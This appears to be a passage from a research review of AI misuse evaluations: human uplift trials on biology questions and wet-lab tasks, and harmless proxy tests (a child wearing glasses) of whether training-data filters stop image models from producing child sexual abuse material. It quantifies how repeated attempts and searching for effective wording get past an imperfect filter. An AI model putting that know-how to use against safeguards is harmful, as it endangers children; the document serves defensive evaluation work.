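On several test sets, novices would have scored higher by copying a model's answers. Models alone scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, about twice the score of novices who used them, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with the novices' 42.2%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including a model-only condition in every uplift study to check for this. They divide the score of people with AI by the score of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher, and call a ratio above 1 *synergy*. The ratio here is about 0.5 for the molecular biology test and 0.7 for LAB-Bench.

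The novices seem to have trusted the models too little. Most tried to verify the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when different models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. If people learn to rely on good models, uplift could rise even if the models don't improve. But an attacker with no answer key can't tell when deferring is a mistake. Novices who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

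On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Novices and AI may really do better together on more open-ended questions. But this is the least reliable of the comparisons between people and models, because a few participants found the exam's questions posted online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting data on it early.

#### How strong the evidence is

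The study provides good evidence that models available in 2025 helped novices with hard biology questions and some coding tasks, but it had few participants. All the results on the six written sets come from the same ten people, who each answered many questions. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. This cancels out differences in ability between people, but it isn't random assignment, and participants could use biology they had learned from a model in the next task without one. Only the 47 people who did the coding tasks were randomly assigned. Some participants had experience testing or prompting AI models, so they may have got more out of them than most novices would.

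Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards, based on the share whose written notes gave no sign of difficulty. Participants may have had difficulties they didn't write down, and the automatic method that coded the notes looks unreliable, since it found signs of a model refusing in 22% of the cases in which participants had no model. The scores are better evidence that safeguards didn't prevent uplift, because participants with AI did much better than those without it.

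### Design choices that change the result

Training affects how much people can get from a model. RAND's teams received a two-page introduction, while OpenAI's participants had a training session, time to practise and a chance to ask questions. Some people in OpenAI's treatment group still never used GPT-4. If a fifth of a group ignores the model and everyone else gains 10 points, the average gain is 8 points. Including non-users is right if the aim is to predict the effect of making a model available, but it understates what a determined user could gain.

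Motivation can matter even more. McCaslin and colleagues warn that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do. Zhang and colleagues paid the participants who answered written questions $28 an hour regardless of their scores, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard question, whereas an attacker might work on a problem for months. Low effort could exaggerate uplift, because asking a model takes less effort than reading papers, or hide it, if people give up before they learn to use the model well.

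Refusals reduce measured uplift, so a study that uses an ordinary commercial model tests the model and its safeguards together. In OpenAI's study, about 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts' conversations with the version that answered directly. Using a helpful-only model avoids this problem, but the ordinary version better shows what a casual user could do.

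Human graders add noise to the results. In RAND's study, formal discussion among the experts lowered the average score by more than half a point, over twice the difference between the teams with and without AI. In 2025 Anthropic said that one set of its weapons questions had "low scoring reliability" because people graded it. OpenAI didn't tell its graders which responses came from people with GPT-4, but graders may be able to tell from the text. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, responses written with AI were about 38 words longer on average. OpenAI acknowledged that longer responses can also score higher for completeness, even when people without AI found the same details but didn't write them down. Multiple-choice tests avoid these problems but are less like real work.

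A control group without AI is also getting harder to find. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and many web pages contain AI-written text. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone in the control group who used generative AI, and somebody watched the experts' screens. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search setting that leaves out AI summaries. None of these measures removes AI-written pages from the web. McCaslin and colleagues add that participants may use a chatbot at home after a session, or talk to someone in the other group. All of this would make the groups more alike and the measured uplift smaller.

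A new model's measured uplift depends on which AI models, if any, the control group can use. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with no AI, 20% with models that anyone can already download, and 25% with the new model. The new model's uplift is a factor of 5 compared with no AI, but only 1.25 compared with the models people already have. The first figure measures how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, and the second measures what releasing this model would add. A company that used only the second could release a long series of models, each with a small uplift over the last, while the total uplift over no AI kept growing.

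Finally, developers release new models faster than researchers can study them. RAND published its results about six months after its teams had used the models. Zhang and colleagues published theirs nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, the newest model they named, and by the end of 2026 developers had replaced it several times. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests, using a formula fitted to earlier uplift studies. Researchers would then run new human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate is worrying. This would save a lot of time, but there is very little data for fitting the formula. Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine public evaluations, which used different tasks and scoring, and four gave no ratio.

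## Measuring how much AI helps novices in a laboratory

The participants in these studies wrote answers, plans and computer programs, but did no hands-on work. Laboratory work can fail in ways that a plan doesn't cover. Someone growing cells has to keep stray bacteria out of the dish and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, and a mistake may not show for days. Instructions may also be wrong for the equipment in the room. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that in an early version of a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

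To measure uplift in practical skill, researchers give novices a laboratory, a goal and harmless materials, and then test what each person has made.

### How a laboratory trial stays safe

The Los Alamos researchers add that, even with harmless materials, no likely mistake should create a hazard. If two harmless substances become dangerous when mixed, they don't belong in the study, even if the task never involves mixing them.

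The largest trial so far took a similar approach. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, an American research nonprofit, tested skills that someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with human cells free of known pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria, and a virus that causes no disease and can't reproduce on its own. The materials for the tasks were unrelated, so the tasks didn't form one working process. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the study. Participants had safety training, and safety officers watched them work.

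### The 2026 randomised trial

Active Site recruited 153 adults from the Boston area through universities, social media and community events. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half came from biological subjects. About four-fifths were undergraduates. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

Every participant had four hours of training in how to use AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with GPT-5 added about two weeks before the study ended. The models ran without safety classifiers. Active Site blocked all known AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could watch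 videos and read forums, but nobody could post a question or message anyone for help.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing the harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

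Hong and colleagues *pre-registered* the trial, meaning they recorded its design and main outcome with an outside registry before it began. The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks (cells, DNA and virus), because a person who failed at any of them could not make a virus. The people who tested the samples and analysed the data didn't know which group each participant was in.

The researchers made two changes during the study, but they didn't yet know who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour one group. They cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, which participants had received too little material to reach. They also switched to a statistical test better suited to rare outcomes. Withholding that information from the researchers also helps with a possible conflict of interest, since one of the funders was the Frontier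 Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

### What the trial found

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
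| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average than the internet group and typically needed three attempts rather than four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group's success rate was also significantly higher (80% against 62.5%).

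That last result is weaker than it looks. People decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group, so the comparison is no longer fully random. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and gives any improvement about half the p-value it would have in the more common two-sided test.

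### What a null result can exclude when few people succeed

When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only nine people completed the tasks, so one or two more successes in either group would have noticeably changed the result.

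Other experts had also been too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

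Because success was rare, the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect. If AI had really raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, doubling the odds, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. For a rise to about 17%, tripling the odds, the chance was 73%. With five finishers in the internet group, at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to finish for the result to be statistically significant. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group.

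The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against the 22-point gain that Hong and colleagues had planned for and the roughly 15-point gain that forecasters expected, but it can't exclude a doubling of the success rate. A doubling would add about seven successes for every hundred novices with this much time and equipment, so how much it would matter depends on how many people might try.

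The trial shows more clearly how many novices succeed at all. Since 4 out of 77 finished, the true completion rate for similar people using mid-2025 models is probably between 2% and 13%. That is fairly reassuring about novices, although the rate without AI wasn't zero either. Experts had disagreed greatly about how well novices would do without AI, according to Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026). Later trials can now compare their results with a measured rate.

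Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of success at the three core tasks. That is correct only if the tasks are independent, and these were not. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, or about one finisher in each, but five people finished in the internet group and four in the AI group. This is partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but it also seems that the same people tended to do well at everything.

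### The later statistical modelling

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For the core sequence, they estimate a multiplier of 1.32 and a 78% probability that AI helps.

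They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. A person can't reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. The 22 comparisons are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence than to 22. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

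Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, although several versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates. A modest benefit seems most likely, but the data don't rule out there being none.

### Why the models didn't help more

Most participants in the AI group used the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though 40% never uploaded an image, which could have helped a model identify what was wrong. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show movements that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

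The models also gave bad advice in the DNA task, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the right ones.

SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. These findings make the null result less reassuring, because better models can fix bad advice more easily than they can make up for a novice's lack of practical skill. But the reanalysis didn't measure how many more novices would have succeeded with better advice.

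### Smaller laboratory studies

The Los Alamos pilot, published in December 2025, had ten participants, all employees of the laboratory with no experience of this kind of work. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. In a three-day task, they had to put a gene into harmless bacteria, get the bacteria to make a human protein, and prepare a sample for testing. Anyone who failed could try once more.

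| Outcome | Internet only (5 people) | With AI (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

These results favour AI but are far too few to establish that it helped. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. The second row is also hard to interpret because experts helped participants who got stuck, so some of the successes without AI may be due to the experts. Some participants found o1's answers so long that reading them slowed the work down.

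The pilot was more useful as a lesson in study design. The Los Alamos researchers concluded that very few people in the control group should be able to finish the task, because uplift is hard to detect if most people succeed without AI. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, since its core sequence was too hard for nearly everyone in both groups. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Active Site did this only in part, and its participants' progress through the separate tasks was more informative than how many of them finished.

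Anthropic ran an even smaller laboratory study in 2025, with eight people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the study's finding as no evidence of uplift. But with four people in each group, even three successes with AI and none without it would not be statistically significant.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes more positive results from the institute's internal studies. Novices using a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the institute does not give the number of participants, the success rates or any results for a control group. A control group is essential because novices may succeed without AI at tasks that experts expect them to find hard. For example, experts had expected novices to find growing cells hard, but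 55% of Active Site's internet group did it without AI. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because persistent people ask more questions and finish more tasks.

The institute published firmer figures for a study in which people without relevant expertise wrote a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). To check its marking scheme, the institute had some AI-written procedures carried out in a laboratory. This is better evidence than marks alone that such procedures can work, but it doesn't show whether the novices could have carried out the procedures they wrote.

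### Are the harmless tasks as hard as the dangerous ones?

The real process would almost certainly be harder than the Active Site trial. Active Site says its harmless virus is generally simpler to make than influenza. It also supplied some ready-made components, simplified the DNA task, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a single process. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up and equip a laboratory, and a real attacker might fail at either step.

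This makes the trial more useful for ruling out a capability, because people who can't complete the easier version in eight weeks are unlikely to complete the harder one in the same time. Whether AI would make more or less difference to the harder version is much less clear. Common techniques have plenty of videos and tutorials, which help people who don't have AI. With a more obscure procedure, the internet group would probably do worse, but the models' answers might also be worse. Most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that success in the trial would correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus, though nobody has tested this.

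Some biologists think that people exaggerate how much skill an attacker would need. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Most novices learned to grow cells, a supposedly difficult skill, without a teacher, which supports this view. But more than four-fifths of participants failed at each of the other two core tasks, with or without AI, which is evidence against it.

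### Do volunteers resemble determined attackers?

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because the volunteers worked under limits that a determined attacker could avoid. The volunteers had 156 hours for the work and four hours of training in using a model, and they weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. An attacker could work for longer, study at home, pay somebody for advice and spend months learning to get better answers from a model.

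In other ways, the volunteers had an easier time. They didn't need to hide what they were doing, and they were probably more able than a typical novice. Those who took a non-verbal reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with a general average of 100, and people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

People with some university training in biology may be more likely than novices to become dangerous with AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they could gain more from it because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and nearly all of their participants had very little experience. A trial with experts would be a better test, but Righetti expects such trials to be substantially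 harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is hard to define, and the work would need closer oversight.

### Do results from mid-2025 apply to newer models?

AI companies released four leading models during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after it ended. Models have continued to improve at tasks that matter in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, such as ambiguous images. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but still had weaknesses.

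Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, still cites the mid-2025 trial for what novices can do in a laboratory. After learning that trial's results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. These are small increases, and the same forecasters had misjudged the first trial. Parry and colleagues also note that models' scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expect. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence that current models give novices little help, especially because bad advice was one thing that held its participants back.

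Righetti's article for METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using written tests to check new models in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took a team of four over a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so a trial could include several models for little extra money. As Righetti acknowledges, the plan depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, and they can't do that once people have downloaded the model.

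## Harmless stand-ins for child sexual abuse imagery

Just as the laboratory trials replaced a dangerous virus with a harmless one, evaluators of image models use proxy concepts. They are not allowed to test directly for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so they test whether a model can draw a harmless subject with a similar structure.

### Combining concepts

A text-to-image model learns from many captioned pictures. In this research, a *concept* is anything that a picture either shows or doesn't, such as a child, a beard or a pair of glasses. Models can often combine concepts that never appeared together in their training data, an ability called *compositional generalisation*. For example, a model trained on many pictures of horses and many of astronauts can usually draw an astronaut on a horse.

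An image model's ability to combine concepts it learned separately is useful for almost everything else, but it creates a problem for child safety. US law defines CSAM by two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A developer could remove every known abuse image from its training data, and the model could still learn both elements from lawful pictures. For this reason, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) asks developers of openly released models to keep pictures of children and adult sexual content out of the same training set.

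In a footnote, Thorn also suggests a lawful test in which evaluators check separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. If the model does both readily and is generally good at combining concepts, it may also be able to produce CSAM. Thorn hedges this inference because when and how models combine concepts is "still an open area of research".

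Testing two abilities separately tells an evaluator little unless the model can also combine them, and the only lawful way to measure that is with harmless pairs of concepts. According to the research Mai and colleagues summarise, a model's ability to produce a combination seems to depend on its separate abilities multiplied together, and it emerges once the model has learned each concept reliably. For instance, if a model gets one concept right 80% of the time and another 50% of the time, simple multiplication gives 40% for the pair. Picture quality falls as the number of concepts rises, and results vary with the wording of the request. None of this research has focused on abuse imagery.

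### Blond hair and eyeglasses

Kale and colleagues ran the experiment on hair colour and eyeglasses described earlier to show that models do combine concepts this way. They took the portraits from a public collection of celebrity photographs. They trained each model on 4,000 pictures of people with one hair colour and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses and different-coloured hair.

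With ordinary sampling, the rate of the combination rose quite suddenly, from about 0.1% with 750 pictures of glasses to the 1.5% reported earlier with 1,000. In the version with black hair, where the researchers tried to bring out the combination, the rate was already 9% with 64 pictures and reached 27% with 250.

The sudden jump suggests that a filter doesn't have to be perfect. If few enough pictures of a concept get through, the model may hardly ever combine it with anything. Kale and colleagues agree that partial cleaning may work, but they think it would have to be thorough, because even with 64 pictures, roughly one in ten of the samples they generated for the combination showed it.

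The experiment is good evidence that models combine concepts, but developers probably can't use it to determine how many pictures are too many. The models were small, and the researchers want to know how the threshold changes with larger ones. Hair and glasses are also easy to combine, because they sit in different parts of a portrait and adding one requires almost no change to the other.

### A child wearing glasses

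The fullest study of this kind, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), tested whether developers can prevent the generation of CSAM by removing pictures of children from the training data. Its stand-in was closer to the real subject. It was a child wearing glasses, with the glasses in place of sexual content. The researchers chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer sees them as a child, but raise no ethical concerns.

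A developer could remove either children or sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues removed children because "child" is the narrower and clearer category. A developer could also remove all people. Earlier researchers did this and then couldn't get their model to draw anybody, but few customers would want such a model.

#### Finding the pictures to remove

Companies' training sets contain billions of pictures, too many to check by hand. Creţu and colleagues therefore compared more than 20 automatic methods of detecting children in pictures. Some estimated ages from faces, some put a yes-or-no question to an AI model that can interpret pictures, some searched the captions for certain words, and some combined these methods. The researchers counted paintings, drawings and partial views of a child's body as pictures of children, which makes the task harder than estimating age from a clear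 face.

The best method detected 93.9% of the pictures of children in a labelled test set. It also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed no child, so nearly two-thirds of the pictures it flagged were false alarms. At that detection rate, filtering a training set of billions of pictures would still leave millions of pictures of children.

The 94% figure applies only to CC3M, one of the study's two collections, which has about 2.3 million pictures with tidied-up captions. The other, LAION-Face, has 34.3 million pictures from the web in which software had found a face. The best method for LAION-Face caught 92.4%, but running it on the whole collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400. Creţu and colleagues therefore used the CC3M filter instead, which caught 87.3% on LAION-Face.

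They then trained models from scratch on each collection, with and without the filter, and kept everything else as similar as they could. Differences between a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart should therefore be due to the filter.

#### Who decides whether an attempt succeeded

People can disagree about whether a picture shows a child wearing glasses, especially when the picture is blurry or the person could be 17 or 20. Creţu and colleagues left the decision to 1,135 adults recruited online. They first told the raters that this was a general study of image labelling, and told them at the end that some of the pictures might have been AI-generated. Each rater saw twelve pictures from a single experiment, so that nobody would compare pictures from different models. Each picture had at least three raters, and about five on average.

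Raters scored each picture from −3 (very confident that it does not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it does). A score of 1 (slightly confident that it does) or more counted as a success. The success rate, *r*, is the share of all ratings that were successes. If three of five raters scored a picture 1 or more, it added three successes and two failures.

This is a lenient standard. A panel that required everybody to agree, or that counted only scores of 2 and 3, would have found a lower rate. But an evaluator checking whether a safeguard fails has some reason to be lenient, because a strict standard could miss some failures.

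### From a success rate to a number of attempts

Someone who wants a certain picture can keep trying, so the success rate of a single attempt understates their chance of eventually getting it. Creţu and colleagues therefore calculated how many attempts a person would need for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *r*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left:

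1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

For the filtered model trained on CC3M, it took 12 attempts to reach the target, which implies that *r* was between about 22% and 24%. If *r* is 23%, the chance of twelve failures in a row is 0.77¹², or about 4.3%, so the chance of at least one success is 95.7%. With eleven attempts it is 94.4%, just short of the target. For LAION-Face, it took 9 attempts, which implies a rate between about 28% and 31%. At 30%, the chance of at least one success is 96.0% with nine attempts and 94.2% with eight.

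| Attempts | Chance of a success if *r* = 23% (close to CC3M) | Chance of a success if *r* = 30% (close to LAION-Face) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 30% |
| 3 | 54% | 66% |
| 6 | 79% | 88% |
| 9 | 90% | 96% |
| 12 | 96% | 99% |

The unfiltered models needed only a few fewer attempts. By this measure, a filter that caught around nine in ten pictures of children gave very little protection against anyone willing to try a dozen times.

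The formula also makes it easy to compare the two studies. In the experiment by Kale and colleagues, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 3,000 attempts, 1.5% to about 200, and 27% to 10. Since a model can produce a picture in seconds, even 3,000 attempts might take only a few hours, so a very low success rate may not be an obstacle.

The calculation assumes that each attempt uses a request chosen at random from the researchers' list. In practice, people would notice which requests worked and repeat them. When Creţu and colleagues searched more systematically for effective wording, the two numbers fell from 12 to 9 and from 9 to 7.

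#### How low would the rate have to be?

Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could call a model secure against a particular kind of misuse if success would take longer than a very long time, such as 20 years. At five seconds per picture, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 42 million.

No panel of raters could confirm a rate like that. Suppose people looked at 900 pictures, the number the researchers generated for their main test of each filtered model, and found no successes. By the same formula, this would exclude only rates above about 0.33%, and a person with a rate of 0.33% would need about 900 attempts. Such a test can easily show that a filter is inadequate, but it would be much less able to show that one is good enough. Creţu and colleagues reach a similar view because they doubt that any count of attempts can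 establish safety when offenders are highly motivated and may be in no hurry.

### What the filter did achieve

The filter did lower raters' confidence that a picture showed a child in glasses, by an average of 2.4 points on the seven-point scale for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. Both figures are adjusted for differences in picture quality and style.

Raters put the average age of the children in the successful pictures at about seven and a half for the unfiltered models and about fifteen for the filtered ones. The count of attempts ignores this difference because it uses the legal definition of a child as anyone under 18. That definition is sensible, but "12 attempts" probably understates how much the filter reduced the model's ability to draw young children. The definition also makes the success rate less certain, because raters can easily mistake a young adult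 for a teenager.

Filtering also made some lawful pictures worse. The filtered LAION-Face model was much less likely to draw a recognisable playground on request, probably because most of the collection's pictures of playgrounds had children in them. On both collections, the filtered models drew mothers who looked older. A developer would have to weigh these losses against a fairly small gain in protection.

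Creţu and colleagues attribute the lower number of attempts on LAION-Face to its size, and infer that filtering would work even less well on the billions of pictures that commercial models learn from. The inference is reasonable, but two collections are thin support for it, and they differed in more than size:

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
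| Pictures of children that the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | at least 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Children as a share of the filtered collection | about 0.6% | about 2.1% |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of success | 12 | 9 |

After filtering, pictures of children were more than three times as common in LAION-Face as in CC3M. The number of attempts could have been smaller for LAION-Face because the collection is larger, because its filter missed a larger share of the pictures of children, or because every picture in it contains a face.

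A filter that missed nothing might do much better. To imitate one, the researchers asked an existing model for pictures of Sprigatito, a cartoon character from the Pokémon games that first appeared after the model was trained. They tried its name and 20 descriptions, five times each, and never got a recognisable picture. One cartoon character is weak evidence about something as common as children, but the result fits the idea that a model can't combine a concept it has never learned with others. But modifying a model later weakens the protection, even if the original filter was perfect.

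### Why the stand-in may mislead

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy, by design, covers only pictures that contain faces. Many of the pictures don't show a body, and any bodies shown are clothed. The researchers also acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, so a model's ability to produce one may differ from its ability to produce the other. They chose glasses on the hypothesis that the two combinations are alike in the ways that matter, but they can't test this directly because doing so would be illegal.

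The figures 12 and 9 are therefore not estimates for CSAM. The true numbers could be much higher if the real combination is harder for a model, or lower if it is easier, and the study contains no evidence for either.

The finding that filtered models could still draw children doesn't depend on how well glasses stand in for sexual content, though, because the study measured it directly. That finding alone defeats the main purpose of the filter, which was to leave the model with only one of the two elements. The proxy is needed only to infer that a model that can draw children can also combine them with something else.

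The evidence for that step is imperfect because the filter missed thousands of pictures of children, some of whom may have been wearing glasses. A model that had seen such pictures wouldn't have had to combine the two concepts itself. Kale and colleagues avoided this problem by removing every picture that showed both features, but they didn't use children as a concept. The two studies support each other, since Kale and colleagues show that models can form a combination they have never seen, and the other study shows that realistic filtering leaves the ability to draw children largely in place.

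A more complex proxy might come closer to the real target, but Creţu and colleagues point out that researchers might need much larger training sets before even the unfiltered model could produce it. Without a capable unfiltered model, they would have nothing to compare the filtered one with. Success would also be harder to judge. The study's raters didn't always agree about something as simple as a child in glasses, and sexual conduct is a more ambiguous category.

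Mai and colleagues list the problem among the field's open questions. In their example, a research team builds a tool to detect models that specialise in CSAM and gets strong results on proxies, but can't tell whether those results apply to real cases.

### What developers say they do

Developers say they either test proxy concepts or avoid CSAM testing altogether. Kale and colleagues cite Thorn's 2024 guidance for the first practice and a 2025 report from Stanford University for the second. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes interviews with 52 people, but only some of them worked at online platforms. The others included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims. The interviews are decent evidence that some companies avoid testing, but they can't show how many do.

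Thorn's *Generative AI Principles* lists eleven companies that have committed to its principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The commitment to red teaming applies only "within the bounds of law", so a developer could keep it with a serious programme of proxy tests or a very light one, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

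Developers describe a model and its testing in a document called a model card. Kale and colleagues looked for the model cards of 14 widely used image and video generators and checked whether each card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit content or CSAM.

| What the public documents contained | Generators |
|---|---|
| Evaluations concerning children, explicit content and CSAM | Sora, Sora 2 |
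| An evaluation of explicit content only | DALL-E 3 |
| A model card, but none of the three | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
| No public model card | Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

OpenAI made all three generators in the first two rows. Google had committed to Thorn's principles before it released Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, yet neither model's card reported any of these evaluations. Kale and colleagues warn that a company may test or protect a model without saying so. They also see a reason to keep some of this information private, since a public record of which models have weak safeguards would help offenders. But a company could report that it ran proxy tests, and roughly how the model did, without revealing where the model is weak.

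In December 2025, Thorn and the UK's AI Security Institute released more detailed guidance for developers and hosting services (Thorn, 2025). The protocol covers training, release and content moderation. If companies adopt it, their practices may at least become easier to compare.

### The strain on testers

One great advantage of a harmless proxy is that ordinary people can look at the results. Creţu and colleagues could pay more than a thousand members of the public $12 an hour to judge their pictures. Doing the same with abuse imagery would be irresponsible because it could cause lasting trauma.

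Kale and colleagues report that research has documented this toll among content moderators, police officers and people who label data for AI companies. Much less is known about red teamers, who may have to think of abusive requests as well as look at the model's output. Proxies remove most of that burden, but Thorn's suggested test still requires someone to check whether a model produces adult sexual content, and a model might produce an illegal picture that nobody asked for. Thorn therefore wants companies to write procedures in advance for reporting and preserving such material, and to train testers to follow them.

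Companies can also reduce how much people see by using software to generate and score many of the tests and review tools that blur pictures. Kale and colleagues doubt that automation can replace human testers entirely, because image models respond unpredictably to unusual requests and offenders keep finding new ones. Thorn recommends giving the remaining testers regular psychological support and training about child sexual abuse. It also advises companies that hire outside testers to check what support the contractor gives its staff, since outsourcing could otherwise move the harm to another firm's employees without reducing it.

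It isn't clear how well any of these measures work for red teamers. To study this, researchers would need access to the testers and their working conditions. Kale and colleagues point out that the companies and contractors who could grant that access may have little incentive to take part.

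## Inspecting an image model without generating images

Tests with harmless stand-ins show what image models can combine in general, but a hosting platform can't use them to determine whether somebody made a particular file to produce abuse images. Most of these files are adaptors, small add-ons that specialise an existing image model. If the suspected content is CSAM, it is a crime to run the obvious check, which is to load the adaptor, ask for that content and look at the result.

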